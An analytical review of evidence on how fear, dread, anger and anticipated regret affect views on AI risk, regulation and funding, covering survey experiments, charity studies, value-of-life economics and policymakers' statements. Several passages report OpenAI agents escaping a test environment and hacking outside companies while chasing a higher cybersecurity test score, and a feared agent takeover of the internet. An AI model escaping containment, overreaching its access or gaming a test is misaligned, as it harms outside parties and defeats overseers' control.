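Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a warning that starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophe. The consultancy played messages to focus groups, whose members turned a dial to show their reactions, and found that this sequence worked for both conservative and liberal men and women. No comparison group heard a different version, so it is impossible to know whether the order mattered or the ending added anything.

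Making a danger feel closer does not always change what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that writing a personal story, rather than reading a ready-made one, made cyberattacks on satellites and cuts to science funding feel closer by almost the same amount (0.38 and 0.36 standard deviations). But it raised policy support by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. The researchers had expected more change on satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. They also used a longer and more sensitive set of policy questions in the satellite experiment, which may account for some of the gap. If politics is the main reason, making an AI catastrophe feel close will change fewer minds about policy as AI becomes more partisan.

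### Before and after a talk at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people went to an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superhuman AI. Nate Soares, who co-wrote it, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised several counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave to the same survey before and after the event.

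Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%", so the median could not move by less than a whole range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer after the event, six gave a lower one, and 54 gave the same one.

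Without a control group, we can't tell how much of this increase the event caused. Some people might have changed their answer anyway after an hour's thought. Others may have felt they ought to give a higher number because a speaker had just argued for one, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey. If people who found the event unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the measured increase is too large.

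A control group would deal with these problems, but it would not separate argument from feeling. If a similar audience heard a talk about black holes and did not change its estimates, it would be clear that the AI event had caused the increase. But one person might have moved to 70% because he heard a good argument that advanced AI would be hard to control, and another because she had spent an hour thinking about the death of everyone she knew. Their answers would look identical because the survey did not measure emotions. To tell these causes apart, the organisers would need bland and vivid versions of the same event, as in the design described earlier.

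Kestin and Soares point out that newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This looks like learning, since newcomers were hearing more of the arguments for the first time, but they were probably also more frightened, since people get used to frightening ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar pattern when people wrote stories about science funding. Policy support rose among those who knew little about the subject and barely changed among the rest.

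Confidence also rose, especially among people whose probability estimates went up. Kestin and Soares take this as a further sign that people were updating their beliefs. The rise in confidence may also be slight evidence against fear as the cause, since psychologists usually associate fear with uncertainty. But people often become more confident after hearing an hour of discussion, whether or not the discussion was good.

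Agreement on policy had little room to rise, because 93% of the 89 people already agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% did, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in the title, so their answers are weak evidence of how the public would respond.

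### Anger and fear

Research on other subjects suggests that anger may change people's views on policy more than fear does. *Emotions and Policy Views*, a draft paper by Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025), tested this with videos about wildfires in California. One video, meant to arouse fear, showed desperate people trapped by the flames. Another, meant to arouse anger, also showed the destruction, but it blamed the power company PG&E for starting the fire by not replacing old equipment, and accused the government of favouring corporations. Each video mostly aroused the intended emotion.

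The anger video strengthened people's belief that humans cause climate change. It also increased support for climate policies, including redistributive ones, and made people more willing to change their own behaviour. The fear video had no significant effect on any of these.

However, the anger video also gave people a reason to want stricter rules. Someone could learn that a company's negligence started a fire and conclude, without feeling angry, that companies need more supervision. Another experiment in the paper partly avoids this problem. In November 2024, the researchers showed some of 3,800 Americans a video about wildfires, corruption and corporate greed, and then asked about other subjects. Those who saw it became more supportive of redistribution, trade protection and tighter immigration rules. Corporate greed might be a reason to support redistribution, but a wildfire isn't a reason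 to support tariffs, so feeling probably explains at least that result. The video aroused some fear and sadness as well as anger, so the experiment doesn't show which feeling was responsible.

The weak result for fear seems to conflict with the UK climate survey described earlier, in which people who felt more fear also supported climate policy more. According to *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), an announcement of the results, that survey asked people how they were feeling at that moment, so their fear may have had nothing to do with the climate. Algan's experiment is better evidence about causes because the researchers decided who watched which video. But Americans have seen many wildfires on the news, so one more frightening video may not have added much. People know less about AI catastrophes, so a frightening account of one could have more effect.

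If anger works the same way for AI, stories about companies cutting corners should increase support for regulation more than stories about extinction. None of the researchers above who tested messages about AI report comparing the two. In the Oxford experiment, people who felt more fear supported regulation more, but some of them may also have been angry at the companies building AI.

Anger and fear may also push risk estimates in opposite directions. In 2001, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that fear makes people pessimistic about risks because it comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control. They expected anger to make people more optimistic because it comes with a sense of certainty and control. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), Lu, Efendic and Feldman repeated three of the original experiments with 780 Americans.

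The theory held for people's optimism in general and for positive and ambiguous events, but not for negative events or people's willingness to take risks. The researchers also tested hope, which is pleasant but involves little certainty or control, and the results did not match the theory's predictions. An AI catastrophe is a negative event, so the theory failed in the case that matters most here. These experiments compared people who tend to be fearful or angry with people who don't, and did not try to change how anyone felt.

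If anger lowers risk estimates and raises support for regulation, a story about a reckless AI company could make readers think a catastrophe is less likely but also make them more eager to regulate the company. A researcher who measured only perceived risk would conclude that the story had backfired.

### Beliefs, policies and how long effects last

The strongest evidence from these experiments is that frightening articles and headlines made people think AI was more dangerous, usually by a small amount. The effects on support for policies are less consistent. In the Oxford experiment, the most frightening article raised support for a six-month pause clearly more than the other articles did. It had no such advantage for regulation, which readers also needed to believe would work. In the US experiment with longer articles, support for regulation rose much less than expectations about AI fell.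 None of the experiments establishes that fear itself caused these changes, because none varied fear while keeping the information the same.

The experiments on AI also give almost no evidence of how long the changes last. Participants gave their views in the same session in which they read or heard the message. The Harvard survey had one of the longest gaps between the first and last answers, at a little over an hour. Hoes and Gilardi collected data over more than four months but surveyed different people each time, so they could not tell whether anyone's views had lasted.

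A follow-up a month later could also help separate the effect of fear from the effect of information. By then, most of the fear aroused by an article should have faded. If people's risk estimates had fallen too, fear would be a plausible cause of the original increase, although people might just have forgotten what they read. If the estimates were still high, the information probably mattered more. Follow-ups could also check behaviour. Many of the Oxford participants said they would read or talk about AI risk within six months, and a short questionnaire at the end of that period would have shown how many did.

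## Evidence from giving and willingness to pay

There seems to be no published study of how people who fund AI safety expect to feel if they do nothing to prevent a disaster or if their gift is wasted. We therefore don't know whether anticipated regret or guilt leads people to fund this work. The closest evidence, none of which concerns AI, comes from experiments on giving to climate and poverty charities, a trial about organ donation, and surveys of how much people would give up to avoid different kinds of death. Of the main giving studies below, only the organ donation trial included questions about anticipated regret.

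### Guilt, fear and small donations

In *Feeling guilty, anxious or still hopeful?*, Bechtoldt, Keller and colleagues showed 301 students in Mainz, Germany, one of four videos, each about four minutes long. One covered the human causes of climate change, to arouse guilt, another covered its consequences, to arouse anxiety, and a third covered the prospects for limiting it, to arouse hope. The fourth was a neutral science video. Each climate video raised the intended emotion. The students had up to €10 each, most of it earned by counting zeros in grids of numbers, and could give some of it to tree-planting projects.

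| Video | Share who gave | Average gift, counting those who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | €2.36 |
| Hope | 56% | €1.68 |
| Anxiety | 61% | €2.02 |
| Guilt | 71% | €2.89 |

None of the climate groups differed significantly from the neutral group on either measure, although students who saw the guilt video gave significantly more than those who saw the hope video. After adjusting for differences between students, such as their past donations, Bechtoldt and colleagues estimate that the guilt video raised the chance of giving by 14 percentage points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). Among students who gave, the hope video lowered the average gift by €0.96 and the anxiety video by €0.76.

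The adjustment is questionable because it includes what students thought other people would and should give, and watching the videos first could have changed those views. The study was also too small to reliably detect changes of less than about 18 percentage points in the chance of giving, so it doesn't show whether guilt appeals work. Earlier experiments that Bechtoldt and colleagues cite don't settle this either. In one, frightening people made no significant difference to climate donations. Sadness raised donations in one experiment and lowered them in another.

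Students who gave felt less guilty afterwards, while those who gave nothing reported no significant change. This fits the idea that people donate partly to relieve an unpleasant feeling. But these students already felt guilty, about harm that people had already done. The study did not measure anticipated guilt, such as that of someone who gives to AI safety because she expects to feel guilty after a disaster. Bechtoldt and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Shipley and van Riper, which found that people who anticipate more guilt also behave in more environmentally friendly ways, but this correlation can't show that anticipated guilt caused the behaviour.

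Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested a more personal appeal, also about climate change. They recruited American parents with a child aged 15 or under. One group read a factual report about two versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. A second group read about the same two futures in letters from a stranger living in 2050. A third read about them in letters that an AI system wrote in the voice of their own child, using details such as the child's name and age. The parents then rated a package of climate policies from 1 to 7 and chose whether to give a $0.50 bonus to a reforestation charity.

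The letters had almost no effect on policy support. Compared with the report, the stranger's letters lowered it by 0.01 points and the child's letters by 0.05. The share of parents who donated was 3 percentage points higher with the stranger's letters and 4 percentage points higher with the child's, but neither difference was significant. The margin of error was about 6 percentage points either way, so a modest effect on giving is still possible.

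Policy support was 0.25 points higher for each extra point of fear about climate change on a five-point scale, and 0.57 points higher for each extra point of motivation to act. But the letters didn't measurably raise fear, guilt, hope or motivation, so the experiment can't show whether raising them would change support. The letters did make parents feel more for people living in 2050. They also made the better future seem less likely, which may have offset any benefit.

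Together, the five feelings in the survey explained 47% of the variation in parents' policy support but only 7% of the variation in whether they donated. The measures may account for part of that gap, since feeling "motivated to take action" is close to supporting action, and a yes-or-no choice about fifty cents is a crude measure of generosity. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that whatever makes people favour AI regulation will also make them donate.

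The results cover the 1,654 parents who opened both scenarios, of whom 659 had the report and 480 had letters from their child. If the groups started out about equal, many more parents gave up on the letters than on the report. Those who continued with the letters were probably more interested on average, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were. Powdthavee and colleagues wanted to study anticipated guilt, among other emotions, but they measured present guilt by asking parents how guilty they felt when they thought about climate change.

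### Regret about choosing the wrong charity

Donors rarely compare charities before they give. In *Searching to avoid regret in charitable giving*, Jhunjhunwala (2023) tested whether one reason is that donors seldom learn how well their money was spent and so have no regret to avoid.

In the experiment, 484 students at Ohio State University decided how to split $80 between themselves and one of four charities working in Africa. One in 40 students actually received the money. The charities were real but appeared under false names, and students could read free information about each before deciding. Half the students knew in advance that if they donated, they would then see the charities' real names and how the charities ranked on performance. Everyone played two rounds, with different charities in each.

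In the first round, 16% of the students who expected a ranking read about all four charities, compared with 9% of the others. In the second round, 43% did, compared with about 10% of the others, and students who expected a ranking also gave to better-ranked charities than the others did. Both groups gave about the same amount of money. Students who expected a ranking gave an average of $42 in both rounds, and the others gave $40 and then $38, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

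The first round is the cleaner test of anticipated regret because nobody had seen a ranking yet, and the effect in that round was small. By the second round, many students had learned that they had picked a poorly ranked charity, and they had also seen what earned a good ranking. Students who reported regret after the first round then read about one more charity, on average, than those who did not, which suggests that regret played a part. But the researchers asked about regret only after the ranking appeared, and a student who likes to do well in quizzes would behave in much the same way.

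If Jhunjhunwala's explanation is right, it should apply strongly to AI safety, as regret theory also implies. No one can rank AI safety groups by how many catastrophes they have averted, whereas evaluators can estimate how many malaria cases a charity prevents. The experiment also suggests that anticipated regret mainly affects where money goes. A donor who fears backing the wrong cause might move money into or out of AI safety without changing how much she gives.

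### A trial that asked about regret

If people who expect to regret inaction are more likely to act, asking people to think about that regret might make more of them act. O'Carroll, Shepherd and colleagues tested this in *Anticipated Regret and Organ Donor Registration* (2017) by posting questionnaires to 14,509 adults in Scotland in April 2012. Every pack contained an organ donor registration form. Six months later, staff at the UK donor register, who did not know which questionnaire anyone had received, checked who had signed up.

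The four groups received different questionnaires, each adding questions to the one before. The first contained only background questions, such as age and whether the person had given blood. The second added questions about feelings towards organ donation, including disgust and the superstition that signing up brings bad luck. The third also asked about general attitudes, what other people would want, and how easy it would be to register. The fourth added two questions about how much the person would regret not registering in the next few months. Filler questions kept the last three questionnaires the same length.

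O'Carroll and colleagues analysed the 9,208 eligible people who weren't already donors.

| Questionnaire | Registered within six months | Registered, among people who completed the key questions |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 6.39% | 130 of 300 (43%) |
| Plus feelings about donation | about 5.3% (this group and the next combined) | 87 of 246 (35%) |
| Plus attitudes, norms and control | about 5.3% (this group and the previous one combined) | 95 of 240 (40%) |
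| Plus anticipated regret | 4.51% | 70 of 191 (37%) |

(The 5.3% is what remains after subtracting the first and last groups from the total of 497 registrations.)

People who received the regret questions were significantly less likely to register as donors than those who received only background questions. O'Carroll and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the questionnaire reminded people of reasons not to register, by asking whether they found donation disgusting or thought doctors might not try as hard to save a registered donor.

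This does not show that thinking about regret makes people less likely to register, because the first and last questionnaires differed by 27 questions, only two of which were about regret. The best comparison is with the third group, whose questionnaire was the same apart from those two. Among people who completed the key questions, 37% registered in the regret group and 40% in the third group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in an earlier pilot, 21.8% of the regret group said they had registered, compared with 7.9% of the comparison group. An effect that large is hard to reconcile with the trial. The pilot relied on people's own reports, whereas the trial checked the register.

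Anticipated regret did predict who registered. In the regret group, 50% of those who expected more regret signed up, compared with 15% of those who expected less. O'Carroll and colleagues cite reviews of studies on condom use, drinking, exercise and careless driving, in which anticipated regret helped to predict people's intentions even after accounting for their attitudes and their sense of what others expected. The researchers conclude that an intervention that actually increased anticipated regret should increase registration.

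People who expected more regret about not registering reported much stronger intentions to register (5.50 against 2.68 on a seven-point scale), but this correlation doesn't show that expecting regret strengthens intention. Someone who already means to register will naturally say she would regret not doing it, so her anticipated regret may be a result of her decision. The trial also didn't measure whether its questions increased anticipated regret, so it tested the effect of asking the questions more than the effect of the emotion.

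Experiments on blood donation suggest the same distinction between predicting giving and increasing it. In a 2008 study, people who received a questionnaire that included regret questions signed up to give blood 8.6% more often over six months than people who received no questionnaire. When the same researchers later tested the regret questions separately, the questions had no added effect. A charity that asks supporters how they would feel if they did nothing about AI may find that those who expect the most regret are its best donors, but this would not show that asking the question made them give more.

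### How economists price dread

Researchers can also look for the influence of feeling in people's willingness to pay to reduce a risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Governments use it to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

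If people value only survival, they should pay the same to avoid two equally likely deaths. If they would instead pay $150 to remove a small chance of dying of cancer but only $100 to remove the same chance of dying in a road accident, the cancer premium is 1.5. Economists often attribute this premium to dread, but most studies don't measure people's feelings. Cancer also differs from a car crash in ways unrelated to dread, since it usually involves months of illness and death may come decades after the exposure that caused it.

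McDonald, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions*, tried to separate these influences. In interviews, they asked 157 residents of Newcastle, in northern England, to trade one risk against another instead of risk against money. Each person first chose between a 50-in-60-million increase in the chance of a fatal road accident and an equal increase in the chance of fatal cancer. If a person chose the road risk, the interviewers raised it until she preferred the cancer risk. If she switched at 100 in 60 million, she regarded the cancer death as twice as bad as the road death.

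Their model divides the ratio of the two values into a premium and a discount for delay:

C/R = (1 + x)/(1 + r)^d

Here C/R is how bad a cancer death is relative to a road death, 1 + x is the premium for cancer, r is the yearly discount rate, and d is how many years after the road death the cancer death occurs. On average, people rated a cancer death in ten years as 0.814 times as bad as a road death the year after next, and a cancer death in 25 years as 0.280 times as bad. Dividing the first figure by the second cancels the premium and gives (1 + r)^15 = 2.9, so r is about 7.4% a year. Substituting this rate into the formula gives a premium of about 1.43.

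But the researchers also asked people directly about cancer and road deaths at the same date, each time with a year of illness before the cancer death. People rated the cancer death as more than nine times as bad, although in theory the two methods should give the same answer. The implied discount rates were also inconsistent. The rate was about 47% a year when people compared a cancer death the year after next with one in ten years. When the later death was 25 years away, it was about 15%, still twice the 7.4%. The premium of 1.43 is also imprecise. Even with the discount rate fixed, the uncertainty in the ten-year figure would allow a premium from about 0.7 to 2.9.

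The study gives better evidence about what causes the premium. When both deaths followed one or two weeks of illness, people rated cancer and road deaths about equally (0.94), so the word "cancer" had no detectable effect. But they rated a cancer death after a year of illness as about eight times as bad as one after six months. McDonald and colleagues conclude that illness accounts for most of the premium.

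This doesn't rule out dread. Someone who is ill for a year before dying has more time to suffer physically than someone who is ill for two weeks, but also more time to dread her death. A survey could separate the two effects by comparing a painless terminal illness that the patient knows about with one that she doesn't.

People also strongly preferred getting cancer later to getting it sooner. This fits Loewenstein's model of dread, in which people usually want to put off permanent losses.

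Other studies disagree about whether there is a premium. McDonald and colleagues review surveys in which people valued avoiding cancer about twice as much as avoiding road deaths in Italy, and about two and a half times as much in the Czech Republic. An American survey found a ratio of 3 when cancer would develop after five years and 1.5 when it would take 25. Another found a premium of 21%. But Magat and colleagues (1996) found no significant difference between fatal lymph cancer and road deaths, and Hammitt and Haninger (2010) found none between cancer and other causes of death. Three studies of how house prices respond to local cancer risks, which avoid the problem of hypothetical answers, also found no evidence of a premium.

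Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the surveys described illness and delay. If a survey doesn't mention delay, respondents may imagine developing cancer immediately and give a high value. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has doubled the value it places on preventing a death when the cause is cancer. A 2012 review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found no evidence for a cancer premium as such and recommended adding the costs of illness separately. McDonald and colleagues also found no support for the doubling.

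### A benchmark for AI spending

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has used the value of a statistical life to ask how much society should spend on AI risk, without any reference to how people feel about it. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, begins with a simple multiplication. US government agencies value preventing a death at around $10 million, so a person should be willing to pay

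1% × $10 million = $100,000

to remove a 1% chance of dying. That is more than a year of average US output per person, which is about $85,000. But it is a single payment to protect all of a person's remaining years. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests, it could justify spending 5% to 10% of income each year until then.

The $100,000 assumes that the money removes the whole risk. Jones's model allows for spending that works less well. In his rough version, three numbers determine the ratio of safety spending to ordinary consumption:

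- A 1% increase in spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of its current level.
- The risk is 1%.
- The rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

Multiplying 0.01, 0.01 and 180 gives 0.018, so society should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

The full model starts from a 1% risk of extinction that comes once, after ten years. Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. People in the model care only about their own lives, not future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%, and the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in one third.

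A rule of thumb in the paper explains the zeros. Under this rule, society should spend nothing if the value of removing the avoidable risk, in years of GDP, multiplied by a measure of how well spending works, is below 1. In the main case, removing the avoidable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP and the effectiveness measure is 5, so the product is 3. With an extinction risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3.

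### Objections to the benchmark

Jones's conclusions depend heavily on what share of extinction risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and there is no good evidence about that. If spending worked a fifth as well as he assumes, the best amount to spend in his main case would be zero. The 1% extinction risk he assumes is also a guess, although it is lower than many experts would give. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

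Another problem is that the $10 million figure comes from much smaller risks. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk. Simple multiplication implies that the calm man who puts the risk at 20% would pay $2 million, which he probably doesn't have. Jones's full model accounts for this limit by making each further cut in consumption more painful than the last.

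Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the threat but questions the comparison with ordinary safety spending. For that comparison, Jones has to assume that the loss of everyone is as bad as the sum of individual deaths, and people may not see it that way. A country also can't easily keep the benefits of preventing extinction for itself. It can give the vaccines it buys to its own citizens first, but making AI safer protects everybody. Other countries could leave it to pay, or even take more risks with AI to get the economic benefits sooner.

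The same problem affects individual donors. Jones's $100,000 is what a person should be willing to pay if everyone pays and the risk disappears. Someone who gives $100,000 alone might reduce her own chance of dying by a tiny fraction of 1%, so by that benchmark she has almost no selfish reason to donate. If she gives anyway, she must care about other people or get something else from it, such as relief from guilt.

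Chevalier compares Jones's figures with what governments have spent on asteroids, which could also cause extinction. She estimates that about $3 billion of US spending has halved the risk of a devastating impact, reducing it by 12 in a million over ten years. In a population of 340 million, that prevents about 4,000 expected deaths at roughly $0.75 million each, compared with Jones's figure of $7.5 million. Chevalier's estimate counts an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed everyone in the country. Counting only asteroids that could end civilisation raises the cost per life to about $1.2 million, still far below Jones's figure.

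Low spending doesn't prove that people put little value on preventing extinction. Chevalier cites a 2023 poll in which only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and so may not press for more money. People may also have little fear of asteroids, which would be a case of too little feeling, like the calm man's. But neither the poll nor the spending figures measured fear.

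### Where dread would enter

Jones's calculation has no term for emotion, but feelings may have influenced its inputs. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many who stayed at home were presumably frightened. Jones says there is little sense that this spending was optimal. Fear could also affect the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people say or show they would pay for safety.

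A dread premium could change the calculation by raising the value of preventing a death. The table uses the figures for cancer to show how the $100,000 would change.

| Assumption | Willingness to pay per person |
|---|---|
| Jones's benchmark | $100,000 |
| Premium of 1.43 | $143,000 |
| Britain's doubling for cancer | $200,000 |
| Premium of 1.43, with deaths ten years away discounted at 7.4% a year | about $70,000 |

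In the last row, the delay more than cancels the premium. (Jones's own model discounts the future at only about 1% a year.) The cancer premium is also a poor guide to AI, because in McDonald's study it came mostly from long illness, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill people quickly. If the catastrophe killed them slowly, such as through hunger, that suffering could justify a higher value, but an economist should estimate that value directly instead of using the cancer figure.

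Dread felt while waiting should be counted in full rather than multiplied by 1%, because the frightened woman suffers from it now, whether or not the disaster ever happens. If she would pay $500 a year for ten years to be free of it, that adds $5,000 to the $100,000, but, as with the safety programme discussed earlier, only if the spending removes her dread.

There is a good argument for counting this relief, since dread is unpleasant and governments already spend money to spare people other distress. McDonald and colleagues also argue that when people are well informed and have thought carefully, policy should respect the extra value they place on avoiding certain kinds of death. But the $10 million may already include some of the value of avoiding dread, and adding it again would count it twice. Reassurance or treatment for anxiety might also relieve dread more cheaply than AI safety research.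 And if more dread meant a bigger budget, campaigners could justify more spending by frightening people, which would make those people worse off.

It is probably best to count dread separately, as a harm to people alive now, and only to the extent that the spending would relieve it. In Jones's model, even a generous allowance for dread would matter less than the estimate of the risk. If the risk is 0.1%, his rule of thumb gives 0.3, and multiplying by a premium of 1.43 raises that only to 0.43, so the best amount to spend is still zero.

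## Evidence from the decisions of policymakers and large funders

A few officials, company heads and foundation directors can change AI policy and spending more than thousands of survey respondents can, but they rarely fill in questionnaires about their feelings. Most of the evidence about them comes from speeches, letters and essays. When a senator uses an argument about regret in a speech, that doesn't show that regret led to her decision, because people often decide for one reason and then give the public another that sounds better.

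### What would count as stronger evidence

Suppose the director of a foundation doubles its budget for AI safety and says she could never forgive herself for doing nothing. If she had written the same thing in a private diary before the decision, it would be harder to dismiss as publicity. The timing of the decision can also be evidence. If she proposed the increase the morning after watching a frightening film that taught her nothing new about AI, fear would be a plausible cause, much as it was in Welch's experiment with *The Shining*. Decisions that follow real accidents are harder to interpret, because accidents usually both frighten and inform people.

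A record of her risk estimates would probably help most. If she put the chance of disaster at 5% both before and after the decision, a change in her estimate can't explain the bigger budget. Her feelings might explain it, but the foundation could also have become richer or received better applications. If her estimate rose from 5% to 10%, doubling the budget is roughly what someone who acts on estimates would do. But fear could have raised the estimate, as the affect heuristic implies.

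### Social media and the Senate hearing of 2023

On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a fake recording of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said it would have been "really frightening" if the software had produced an endorsement of Vladimir Putin instead. According to the official record, the committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he then said that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and "failed to seize that moment", which led to online predators and toxic content. He said Congress now had an obligation to act on AI before the risks became real.

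This sounds like anticipated regret, but a senator could say the same thing for other reasons.

| Motive | What she thinks | When it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Delay let the harm spread last time, so it probably will again | If AI turned out to be easier to fix later than social media |
| Anticipated regret | I would feel terrible if we made the same mistake twice | If she would never find out whether acting sooner would have helped |
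| Fear of blame | Voters would hold me responsible | If the vote were secret, or she were about to retire |

Blumenthal's own explanation fits learning best. In September 2023, the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* quoted him as saying that AI, once out of the barn, would be even harder to contain than social media. Someone could believe this claim about how technologies spread without expecting to feel anything. Roll Call's *Senators use hearings to explore regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) also described the argument he made in May as a lesson for Congress. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who testified, similarly said that slow action on social media had locked in bad decisions with lasting effects.

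Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, came closer to anticipated regret when he asked "what will we say, as we look back at this moment" about the new technologies. But he named no feeling, and he said nobody in the room knew whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. If it turns out more like the printing press, people might regret having delayed it.

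Fear of blame is harder to find in the record, partly because a politician has little reason to admit it. A member who says that Congress failed also takes little personal blame, since it is shared among hundreds of people. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said that the abuse of children on social media had gone almost two decades without attention. The committee had unanimously passed four bills on it the week before, so the senators could criticise past delay while pointing to their own recent action.

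Later in the hearing, according to a rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023), Blumenthal quoted an earlier statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, and Altman replied that it was the industry causing significant harm to the world.

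None of the three senators who made opening statements gave a probability for any of the harms they described. This is only weak evidence of probability neglect, because politicians rarely give probabilities in opening statements.

The argument also produced little federal law. Blumenthal said in September 2023 that he hoped to present legislation by the end of the year. Three years later, The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* still described Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation. This suggests that an appeal to past mistakes, even one both parties accept, is not enough to get most of Congress to act. It doesn't show that the senators were insincere, since a few senators can't pass a law alone.

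### A security breach and a letter

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause training.

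This is unusually good evidence by the standards above, since a decision-maker reported both a strong feeling and a costly decision soon after the same event. But the breach also revealed what AI agents could do and how badly OpenAI had contained them. Even a company head who felt nothing would have had good reasons to stop training until engineers fixed the problem.

A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, as reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.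 More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The signatories want to avoid a situation in which the world needs to slow AI down and nobody has developed the tools to do it. Someone might dread that situation, but she can also support the letter on the basis of a simple calculation. If there is a 10% chance that the world will need these tools, and they cost little to develop, they are probably worth having.

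Some signatories explained why they signed. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatures from the first day and 70 comments. David Clyde of OpenAI wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jon Wolverton of Google wrote that a way to slow down would help everyone "sleep a bit better at night", which sounds like relief from dread. Swante Scholz, also of Google, worried that the company was making a catastrophe more likely, which is closer to guilt.

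Others signed without expressing any such feeling. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace of development was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely but considered the chance of catastrophe high enough to take seriously. A signature is therefore weak evidence of whether a person is frightened or how large they think the risk is. The comments are also a poor sample, since only 6% of signatories left one, and those who did knew that colleagues and journalists could read it.

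### Amodei's change of mind

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

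Amodei's position had changed, but so had his estimate of the danger. Anthropic's own assessment of the risk that its models would go off the rails had risen from "very low" to "low" the month before, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The case therefore cannot separate the effect of fear from that of a higher risk estimate, because both predict what he did.

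He also changed his mind about what a delay would achieve. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two. A person may therefore start funding efforts to prevent a disaster because she expects them to achieve more, even if her feelings and her estimate of the risk haven't changed.

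In the most personal passage of the essay, however, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Someone driven mainly by those experiences would presumably want AI to advance faster. He may have included them partly to show that he isn't hostile to the technology, which is one reason to be careful about inferring motives from an essay.

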